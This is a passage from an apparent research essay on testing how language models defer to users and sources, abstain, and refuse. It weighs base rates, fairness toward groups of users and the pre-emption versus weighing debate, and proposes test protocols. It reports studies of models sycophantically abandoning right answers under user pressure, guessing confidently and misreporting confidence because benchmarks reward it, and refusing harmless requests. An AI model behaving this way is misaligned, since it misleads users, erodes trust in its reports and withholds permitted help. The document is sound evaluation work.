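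p has to come from the kinds of questions people will ask, because a single model's accuracy can vary widely between them. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered 24.7% of questions about little-known people and things and 80.7% of numerical reasoning problems. With f at 0.1, h at 0.6 and q at 0.5, a rule of always switching would raise accuracy by 20 points on the first set and lower it by 2 on the second.

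Changing p alone can give a badly wrong prediction, however, because k and c also depend on the questions. On the exam questions with long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Combined with its starting accuracy of 85.9% on the science questions, those rates predict a loss of 5.6 points there. Lee observed a gain of 3.9 points, since the model dropped only 3.6% of its right answers on that set. This also qualifies the warning about improving models, because a better model may drop a smaller share of its right answers, and then the habit need not become a flaw.

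The remedy is to measure the rates on questions like those in the setting, or to split the test into kinds of question and weight each kind by how often it will come up. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models to judge 240 short moral stories and sorted the stories by how consistent each model's own verdicts were. Overall, a user's opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict by 25.5 percentage points. The increase was 17.5 points on stories where its verdicts had always agreed and 91.7 points on ten stories where they were closer to evenly split. A setting with equal numbers of these two kinds of story would give an increase of about 55 points. The stories have no agreed right answers, so these figures don't measure how often the model errs.

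Base rates also determine whether a fix is worthwhile. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist empty objections on a set of fact-checking questions. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when the user supplied sound evidence fell by 48.9 points. By those figures, the training helps overall only if empty objections to right answers are more than about 1.5 times as common as sound corrections of wrong ones. The ratio would need to be higher still, because the training also lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers by 7.1 points.

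### When nobody knows the base rates

Before a launch, a developer may have only rough guesses at p, f, h and q, but she can still report the break-even point and its possible range. Suppose she thinks f is between 0.1 and 0.2, h between 0.25 and 0.6, and q between 0.5 and 1. The break-even point for always switching is then between 38% and 86%. If 90% or more of the model's first answers are right, switching lowers accuracy under every assumption in her range, and she can reject the habit without more data. If 75% are right, the verdict depends on facts about users that she doesn't have, so she should withhold judgment.

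Once people are using the model, an evaluator has an easier method than estimating each quantity. She can take a random sample of conversations in which the user objected and count how often each side was right. Suppose that in 200 objections the model's first answer was right 90 times, the user's alternative 70 times and neither 40 times. Switching every time would have produced 20 fewer right answers than never switching. If the two sides were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 10% of the time, so she would need a bigger sample before calling the habit of switching a flaw.

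A new sample is needed when the model or its users change. The sample also can't be used to predict how well the habit will work in a better model, because it doesn't separate the model's accuracy from the users' skill at spotting errors.

### Do models use the base rates they are told?

A developer who knows the base rates could put them in the model's instructions, for instance by telling the staff-only library chatbot who its users are. This works only if the model weighs the information correctly.

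People tend to neglect base rates given as probabilities but do better with counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000", according to research reviewed in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier study that found GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) suggests that many current models have the opposite fault. Laubrock asked six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%, and he recorded the probability the model put on each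 answer.

A share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 that a text is by an AI, and a share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, an ideal reasoner who took the sentence at face value would therefore multiply its odds for every text by 16. This is a shift of 2.77 on the logarithmic scale that Laubrock uses.

Before post-training, the models shifted by between 0.18 and 1.40, or 6 to 51% of the ideal amount. Afterward, five of the six shifted by between 3.67 and 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The largest shift multiplies the odds by more than 50,000. The sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21, about as little as before.

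Giving a base rate too much weight can reverse an answer. Suppose a text's style favours a human author by 9 to 1, but the stated share of AI texts is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 for AI. The correct combined odds are 9 to 4 that a human wrote it. A model that gives the stated share twice its proper weight on the logarithmic scale squares the 4 to 1 odds to 16 to 1, which makes the combined odds 16 to 9 for AI. Similarly, a chatbot told that "most users are staff" might accept a correction even from someone who says he is guessing.

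Laubrock treats the ideal shift as a reference point, not as a norm. The post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, so part of their excess over it reflects overall confidence. Wording also affected the shift, which for post-trained Gemma 3 4B was 10.65 when the sentence named the share of AI texts first and 5.61 when it named the share of human texts first. The models were also small and poor at the task. Until someone tests larger models on claims made by users, a developer who states a base rate should vary the number and check that the model's deference changes by a sensible amount.

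### Base rates about groups of people

The base rates discussed so far are about answers and objections. Base rates about groups of people raise the further concern that relying on them can be unfair, or a flaw in itself, even when they are accurate.

Suppose the public library's chatbot receives 1,000 objections to its answers on yes-or-no questions. Of these, 800 come from fluent writers of English, who are right 60% of the time, and 200 come from people who write it as a second language, who are right 40% of the time. If the chatbot switches its answer for everyone, it gets 560 questions right. If it switches only for the fluent writers, it gets 600 right. The second policy is better by the formula, but it rejects all 80 correct objections from the second-language writers.

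Someone in that group who knows the opening hours can reasonably complain that the chatbot rejects what she says because of other people's errors. She can expect the same treatment from any system that uses the same figures. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than she deserves. The chatbot's figures are accurate, so this may not be prejudice in the usual sense, but it affects her in much the same way.

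Ignoring the figures also harms people, because 40 more of them get a wrong answer. That harm is serious if those are the only two policies available, but they rarely are. If the chatbot checked the timetable whenever anyone objected, and the timetable settled 95% of cases, it would get 950 right answers. The gain from sorting people by their English is small by comparison, and disappears once the chatbot has the better evidence.

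Group figures are also easy to get wrong. A chatbot that already dismisses one group's corrections discourages people in that group from offering them, and the few corrections left in the logs may not be typical. A model may also have no figures, only an association learned from human writing. Cassam distinguishes suspicion of politicians based on long experience from suspicion based on dislike, and the model's association may likewise come from the writers' experience or from their dislike.

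The objection doesn't apply to every use of base rates. Nobody is wronged when a model assumes that most pairs of drugs don't interact. It also doesn't seem unfair to give more weight to what someone who works at the branch says about its opening hours, since her job lets her know them in a way that fluency in English doesn't. The line between fair and unfair uses isn't always sharp, because jobs, like ways of writing, are unevenly spread across social groups.

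An evaluator can test whether a model relies on group membership by changing only the signs of membership, keeping the claim and the reasons for it fixed, and checking whether the answers change. She should also calculate the net effect on knowledge separately for each group, since a habit can have an acceptable average effect while keeping one group from learning or correcting anything. Relying on the group is an epistemic flaw when better evidence is easy to get. If there is no better evidence, it may be the most accurate policy available, though a developer can still reject it as unfair.

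## Testing deference

A model can accept some objections and reject others, and a good test measures how well it chooses. The evaluator therefore needs a standard for which claims deserve deference. Philosophers have developed two main standards for people who consult experts.

### What deference to an expert requires

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the more demanding standard, the pre-emption view. She claims that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). On this view, a patient with her own theory about a rash should stop relying on that theory once a dermatologist gives a diagnosis.

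The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a novice on 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the expert is right in 79% of those disagreements. The novice gets 90% right if she always follows the expert, and whenever she overrules him she is probably making a mistake.

On the rival view, the novice should treat an expert's word as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Jennifer Lackey, who discusses the dispute in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), is among those who think pre-emption is never the right response. In the example, weighing the evidence leads to the same answers as pre-emption but to different degrees of confidence, so a test that records only a model's answers can't distinguish the two policies. A novice who pre-empts will be 90%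 sure every time. If she weighs the evidence, she will be about 95% sure when she and the expert agree and 79% sure when they don't, so she will know which answers to check.

Pre-emption is also risky when the expert has overlooked something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lackey adds that people who grow up among extremists will choose their authorities by the extremists' standards, and pre-emption then leaves them no way to correct what they learn. A model is in a similar position if its prompt describes a bad source as trustworthy.

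In a chatbot conversation, the model is often the expert. But Jäger points out that authority is relative to a subject and may come only from being in the right place, as when someone phones from abroad to say that the sun is shining there. A user standing outside a library may therefore deserve deference about whether its door is locked, but not about astronomy, which the model knows better than nearly all of its users.

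In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright argues against extending pre-emption from politics to belief. According to Jäger, she thinks this would encourage closed-mindedness by letting experts replace all reasons from other people with the fact that the experts themselves already hold a belief.

A model should weigh a user's disagreement as evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 79%, and it should keep its answer. A second, independent user who disagrees should lower it to 62%, and a third to 41%, so the model should then switch. Three objections from the same user shouldn't be counted as objections from three users.

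Zagzebski (2017) also thinks that testimony can oblige someone to give up a firm belief. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* discusses a father who still believes that his son is alive, despite detailed and repeated reports of the son's death from sources the father has always had good reason to trust. If he is rational, she argues, he will give up the belief. A model that kept a belief no matter how much testimony it received against it would be irrational in the same way.

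*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) shows that the dispute between the two views continues. The weighing view is more useful for testing models because it applies to weak sources as well as strong ones and fits the evidence criterion, which judges a change of answer by the evidence the model had. Tests can still borrow an idea from pre-emption. A review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* explains that deference to an authority doesn't depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the authority had said the opposite, the person deferring would have had reason to believe the opposite. She applies this even to thermometers and GPS systems, so it should also apply to a model's lookup tools. An evaluator can check for it by reversing the source's claim and seeing whether the model still follows the source. Deference has limits, since a patient should stop trusting a doctor who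 tells her to take 4,000 pills a day.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested how much the source of a claim affects four recent models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In the main experiments, they took questions that a model could answer correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To pick a tempting wrong option, they had another model score all the options and used the highest-scoring wrong one.

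The researchers kept the wrong option fixed and varied the source endorsing it: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts, or a lookup tool the model had called. Users changed the models' answers far less often than credible sources did, but more often than friends did.

Results from the lookup tool influenced models especially strongly. A user's report of the tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself. This is a weakness because a user can misread or invent a result, so models should give the report less weight than the result.

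In another experiment, the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the source more often as the stated accuracy rose. Models should do this, but the result doesn't show that they switched to following the source at the right level of accuracy.

Suppose a question has ten options, and a model initially gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the source's answer 5%, or odds of 16 to 1. If the source is 90% accurate and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it is 81 times as likely to name its option when that option is right as when the model's answer is right. Since 81 is more than 16, the model should switch. For the sources with 50% and 20% accuracy, the ratios are 9 and 2.25, so the model should keep its own answer.

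But the researchers chose a tempting wrong option, and a real source's mistakes would tend to fall on that option. If half of them did, the figure for the 90% source would drop from 81 to 18, which is barely enough to justify switching. A model that resisted a 90% source on some of these questions may therefore have been reasoning well.

The researchers also had the user and a more credible source disagree, for instance by having a professor endorse one wrong option and the user another. They swapped the options and the order of the two statements to cancel out any preference for a particular option or order. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin, so they don't simply put the user first.

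### Why a low sycophancy score can be a bad sign

When Shapira and colleagues compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, half of the claims were false and half were corrections of wrong first answers.

| | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts a reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These rates combine good and bad changes, but they set limits on each. Even if every answer that Opus 5 changed for a reliable source was a correction, it corrected only 54% of its wrong answers and kept the other 46%, although a source described as trustworthy had given it the right ones. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every correction from users, it abandoned at least 56% of its right answers when a user endorsed a wrong one.

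Opus 5 scores low on sycophancy partly because it seldom changes its answer for anyone. Replacing the user with an expert, a textbook or a tool raises the rate at which it changes its answer by only 6 points, which suggests stubbornness.

A more favourable explanation is that Opus 5 may be more confident in its first answers, and a model that is usually right has good reason to stick to its answers. It had no evidence that the researchers had chosen questions so that half of its first answers were wrong. But differences in confidence can't explain everything, since treatments against sycophancy lowered both kinds of deference within a single model.

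### Does the model want approval?

As described earlier, the models deferred to users about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. This is evidence against the view of many researchers that sycophancy is an attempt to win the user's approval.

This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about who was reading. Shapira and colleagues therefore asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a side task that depended on it. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the answer and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The best choice was therefore RELAY when the user would receive the answer and SAFE when the user wouldn't. The researchers report that the models understood who would receive the answer and used that information when the task depended on it.

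The experiment is evidence against one kind of approval-seeking, in which a model adjusts its answer to please whoever is reading. But the habit of accepting claims in the prompt may still have come from approval. If people rated agreeable answers higher during training, a model could have learned the habit and could keep it even when nobody is there to please.

The design may also have weakened the motive it was meant to detect, which is seeking approval. The instructions in both conditions stated that only factual correctness affected the score, so a model that seeks approval only when approval is rewarded would have had no reason to seek it.

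### Can a developer remove only the bad deference?

If the same parts of a model produce both sycophancy and useful deference, removing one without damaging the other will be hard. Shapira and colleagues set weights to zero in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the results show how closely sycophancy and useful deference are linked.

To choose the weights, the researchers estimated how setting each one to zero would change the loss, a number that is higher when the model finds an answer less likely. The estimate for a weight w is

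predicted change in loss = −w × (rate at which the loss changes as w increases)

They averaged this over 512 examples in which the model had given way to a user. They protected the weights that seemed most important for 512 ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 other weights whose removal they predicted would make the model least likely to give way.

The next table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, before and after. The shifts are in log-odds, so a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

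| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, removing the targeted weights reduced the effect of users' false claims by 35% and the effect of reliable corrections by 53%, so it damaged the useful behaviour more. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. Removing the same number of similar weights at random had almost no effect on sycophancy.

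The researchers then chose weights again, this time using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two kinds of deference therefore share some weights but not all, and a better method might separate them.

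Instructing Llama to avoid being "overly agreeable" reduced sycophancy more than removing weights did. On one set of prompts, the share of answers that users could change fell from 57% to 22% with the instruction, compared with 38% after removing the weights. But the instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 62% to 37%, so developers who measured only sycophancy would have preferred the instruction without seeing this loss.

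Flattery needs separate tests, because removing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' poems and arguments, or excessive agreement with their views about personal conflicts.

### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Tests like these need questions with known answers. *BASIL* instead checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so its method also works for questions without known answers, such as those about morality or the likely outcome of a negotiation.

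Suppose Anna skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away. Call the claim that this was morally acceptable X. The evidence, E, is that she supports three children and can't take more days off work. The tester asks the model for the probability of X, and then for the probability of E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X once it learns E:

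P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

In an invented example, two models both give initial probabilities of 40%, 60% and 20%, so the result is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. The tester compares this with what each model says in response to three prompts. One presents only the evidence, another attributes the conclusion to a named third party, and the last attributes it to the user.

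| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 75% | 50% |
| A third party believes X | 78% | 53% |
| The user believes X | 85% | 60% |
| Error with evidence only | 8 points | 17 points |
| Error with the user's belief | 18 points | 7 points |

Both models move 10 points towards the user, 7 more than they would for a third party. This more than doubles the error in A, which had already updated too much, but removes most of the error in B, which had updated too little. *BASIL* calls the effect in B a "compensatory distortion", because the model gets closer to the right probability for the wrong reason.

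The experiments covered small open models as well as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All models in the main comparison moved further towards a belief when it was the user's than when it was a third party's, but by varying amounts. For GPT-4o mini, adding the user's belief to the evidence shifted the log-odds by 0.40, and only 0.08 of that depended on the belief being the user's. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, the shift was 1.16, and nearly all of it was specific to the user. Llama's total shift fell to 0.51 when the researchers asked for each probability five times, so measurements for the weakest models depend heavily on the method.

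The effect on error varied as the example suggests. In GPT-4o mini, the user's belief raised the typical error by about 10 percentage points where the model had updated too much, and lowered it by about 10 where it had updated too little. The overall change was close to zero, which would have looked like no effect. But part of this pattern is true by definition. The comparison included only cases where the probability had risen towards the user's belief, and if it was already too high, any rise must increase the error. The experiments were needed only to measure the size of the changes and how often models that had updated too little would overshoot.

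Comparing evidence alone with the user's belief also involves a change in wording, which could itself shift the answer. The evidence-only prompt says "Suppose we know" that the evidence is true, while the other two say that someone believes X because of the evidence. The comparison between the user and the third party is fairer, because those prompts differ only in who holds the belief.

Training can improve a model's result on that comparison without removing its deference. *BASIL* describes training Llama 3.2 1B on examples in which its own probabilities had been consistent. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, so the model had largely stopped favouring them. But it now deferred to third parties, for whom the shift rose from about zero to 0.66.

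The most important limit is that probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. Suppose a library's chatbot gives a 5% probability that a branch is open on Monday. It is then told that the lights are on. It gives a 90% probability of this if the branch is open and 30% if it is closed, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the branch is open should rise to 14%. If the chatbot gives 14%, then moves to 60% after a user says the branch is open, its error by this measure rises from zero to 46 points. But if the branch is open, 60% is much closer to the truth than 14%.

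The calculation also gives no weight to what the user says, so it counts all deference as error unless it offsets another mistake. Ignoring the user's statement is reasonable when she knows no more than a stranger would, but not when she has better information, for example because she is standing outside the branch.

### A verdict on one model

Sonnet 5's deference to users who give no reason for their claims shows how the criteria differ. Under the outcome criterion, deferring is sound when the model accepts a correction and a fault when it abandons a right answer. Sonnet 5 deferred 78% of the time, but that rate combines both cases and doesn't show which was more common. On a test where half of the first answers were wrong, it could mean anything from a 22-point gain in accuracy to a 22-point loss.

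The evidence criterion gives a clearer result. Suppose Sonnet 5 is 90% sure of its answer to a question with ten options and gives the user's option 5%. Even if the user's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, switching is justified only if the user is right more than two-thirds of the time on such questions. Nothing in the prompt suggests the user is that reliable. Deferring would be reasonable when the model was nearly undecided, but a model that abandons at least 56% of its right answers probably does not defer only in those cases. Its deference to users is therefore a fault, although its deference to sources that the prompt described as trustworthy is mostly sound.

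Under the obstruction criterion, the verdict depends on the setting. Suppose users object as often as the real users in the previous section did, and always know the right answer when the model is wrong. If Sonnet 5 responds to them as it did in the test, its deference helps when fewer than 41% of its first answers are right and does harm when more than 69% are. In between, the verdict depends on how its 78% divides into good and bad changes. In a product where 90% of first answers are right, deference would lower accuracy by at least 7 points, which makes it a flaw. In a product that depends on reliable documents to correct the model, Opus 5's resistance would be the more serious flaw.

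### A test protocol

An evaluator can separate these faults with a fairly small experiment:

1. Ask the model questions from the setting without anyone's opinion attached, and record its answers and probabilities. Keep 400 questions it gets right and 400 it gets wrong, which is enough to measure each rate to within about 5 points.
2. Ask again with a claim that contradicts the first answer. The claim should be true where the model was wrong, and false but tempting where it was right.
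3. Test each claim with four sources: a user with no evidence, a third party with no evidence, a user with good evidence and a third party with the same good evidence. Vary the wording.
4. Calculate the rate of switching separately for right and wrong first answers, then weight the two by how common they are in the setting.

The pattern across the four sources shows what kind of deference the model has. These rates are invented.

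| Model | User, no evidence | Third party, no evidence | User, good evidence | Third party, good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 10% | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| Sycophantic | 70% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Gullible | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

Many sycophancy tests measure only the first column, so they would give the discriminating and stubborn models the same score and wouldn't show that the gullible model defers to everyone.

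Comparing how often a model changes right and wrong first answers in response to the same source shows whether it also uses its own knowledge. A model usually has less confidence in its wrong answers, so if it weighs the source's claims against that confidence, it should change wrong answers more often than right ones. If it changes both equally often, it is probably responding only to the source.

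The evaluator should also repeat some challenges within a conversation, because a model that resists once may give way later. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) challenged models with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nobody is entitled to be confident of anything. Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave way least often to a single argument, in 23% of cases. After a counter-argument and a further request to reconsider, its position weakened in 32% of cases, compared with 11% for Llama 3.3 70B, which had given way to the first argument 61% of the time. This is partly because Nemotron had given way less often at first, so its position had more room to weaken, but a test that stopped after one challenge would have missed the later weakening.

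## Testing caution

A model may withhold an answer because it could be false, or because it could be true and dangerous. A library chatbot is avoiding error when it says it doesn't know whether a branch opens on a bank holiday. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal is meant to prevent harm, and the model may be able to explain the chemistry correctly. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes these two reasons and argues that counting safety refusals in a test of ability would confound the score.

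Refusals need a different standard because they can have a good practical reason. The obstruction criterion, read literally, would wrongly count any policy of refusing dangerous requests as an epistemic flaw, because every such policy systematically keeps some people from knowledge. A pharmacist who won't tell a stranger which poisons are hard to detect has no defect as a knower or as a teacher, since withholding the answer protects someone. The criterion does apply when a refusal protects nobody. It also applies when a model claims not to know something it does know, because the user then leaves with a false belief as well as no answer.

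A model may decline to give a drug dose because it could get the dose wrong or because the answer could cause harm. To find out which, an evaluator can paste the correct dose from a medical reference into the prompt and ask again. If the model still declines, it is probably trying to prevent harm, since it is unlikely to make an error when it can copy the dose from the prompt.

### Why no single level of caution is right

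In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James pointed out that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believes everything she hears picks up many truths along with many falsehoods. She could avoid the falsehoods by believing nothing, but she would also miss the truths. James was replying to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

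James was writing about people's own beliefs, and he thought temperament partly determines how they balance the two aims. A model answers other people, so the balance should depend on what a false answer would do to them. A model that is equally cautious about library hours and drug doses is either too cautious about the first or not cautious enough about the second.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0. L does the same job as the penalty for a false belief in the earlier count of knowledge gained and lost. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

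p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With no penalty, the model should always guess. If L is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% if L is 3 and 90% if L is 9.

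The rule changes if abstaining has its own value, a. Answering is then better only if p exceeds (L + a) ÷ (1 + L). Suppose L is 3. If half of the users who hear "I don't know" find the answer elsewhere, a is 0.5 and the model needs 87.5% confidence. If abstaining leaves a user without an answer and that counts as a loss of half a point, a is −0.5 and the model needs only 62.5%.

### Why tests reward guessing

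Most tests of language models set L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so students can only gain by guessing. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will score higher. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the guesser.

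Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. By guessing, it raises its accuracy from 60% to 64%, and a leaderboard would show an improvement. If the test gave 1 point per correct answer and deducted 3 per error, guessing would lower its score from 60 to −44.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same effect. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, which shows that it could have answered some of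 the questions it had skipped.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is weaker as an explanation of why today's models guess, because nobody has measured how much of the guessing comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that abstains more and scores slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also describe an earlier cause in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, have to be learned one by one. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of invented answers is at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about 20% of them. A model may be unable to give the right birthday, but inventing one is a habit, because it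 could abstain instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the same reason for denying that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

If guessing is only a response to the scoring, models should guess less when the prompt states a penalty. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model that abstaining would earn partial credit, set so that the model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%. All four abstained more as the required confidence rose, but at 75% and 90% each would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

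Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to the stated penalty. They varied it from 0.1 to 100 points and used questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. Models answered nearly everything, even when the rule required 99% confidence. The disagreement between the two studies could come from their different models or their different questions. Whether a prompt states a reward for abstaining or a penalty seems less likely to matter, because a small check by Kalai and colleagues found similar results for both.

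Wang and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence, which helps to separate poor confidence estimates from a failure to act on them. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the rule requires at least 91% confidence to answer. GPT-5-nano reported 51% on average, yet its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. When the researchers applied the rule to its reported confidence, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, so the model had reported useful doubts but hadn't acted on them. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, far above its accuracy. Applying the rule raised its score only from −0.52 to −0.17, which suggests that much of its problem was overconfidence.

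A model that abstains often may not be following the rule either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, using prompts that stated the required confidence. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Required confidence | Rule alone | Rule with the "I abstain" line |
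|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

Adding one line about the form of the reply greatly increased abstention, but raising the required confidence didn't increase it at all. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the model was responding to the stakes.

With the "I abstain" line, the models abstained on many questions that they could have answered well. The right-hand column alone doesn't show this, because a model that is less than 50% confident of nearly everything should abstain nearly always, whichever of the three rules it has. But Moon also adjusted the models' judgements of their own answers to match how often those answers were right, and kept an answer only when the adjusted figure exceeded 50%. This covered 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7%.

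Moon then showed each model its own answer with the probability that it was correct, so the model had nothing to estimate, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer when the rule requires 50% and abstain when it requires 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it. Two larger open models did much better on this exercise but still hardly changed how often they answered without being given the probability. All of these models are small, so the result may not hold for frontier models, which did respond to the stated rule in the SimpleQA tests.

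A model isn't always at fault when larger penalties don't make it more cautious, as a third study shows. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly every time with the right option present. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to 2 points made almost no difference. However, a right choice would have earned 4 points, so the higher penalty only raised the confidence needed to justify choosing an option from 11% to 33%. A model that was 60% sure of an option should have chosen it under every penalty tested. Its fault would be having that much confidence in a wrong option on a problem it had already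 solved correctly.

The instruction's wording had a larger effect. When the prompt gave the scoring rule without mentioning that every option might be wrong, GPT-5-mini's wrong choices rose from 12.8% to 23.5%.

### Measuring refusal

An evaluator testing refusals has to count errors on harmful and harmless requests separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model can raise H by refusing more of everything, but this also raises F.

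Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates that change from a real improvement. Imagine that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because a novelist and a poisoner may ask similar questions. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level. If the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution with the same spread, H and F determine two numbers:

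sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

response threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, which is zero for a model that can't tell them apart. The response threshold c, which research papers call the criterion, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model needs more evidence before it refuses.

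A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 3.29 and a threshold of 0. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 95% of its refusals are right. But suppose that only 1 in 1,000 requests to a public chatbot is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its refusals are then right, although its sensitivity and threshold haven't changed.

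### Where the threshold should be

A model doesn't necessarily refuse too much just because only 2% of its refusals are right. If the 95 right refusals prevented deaths, they might justify annoying 4,995 users. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each of the two errors is.

Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that answering a harmful request is R times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The model should refuse when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected loss from refusing:

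P(harmful) × R > P(harmless)

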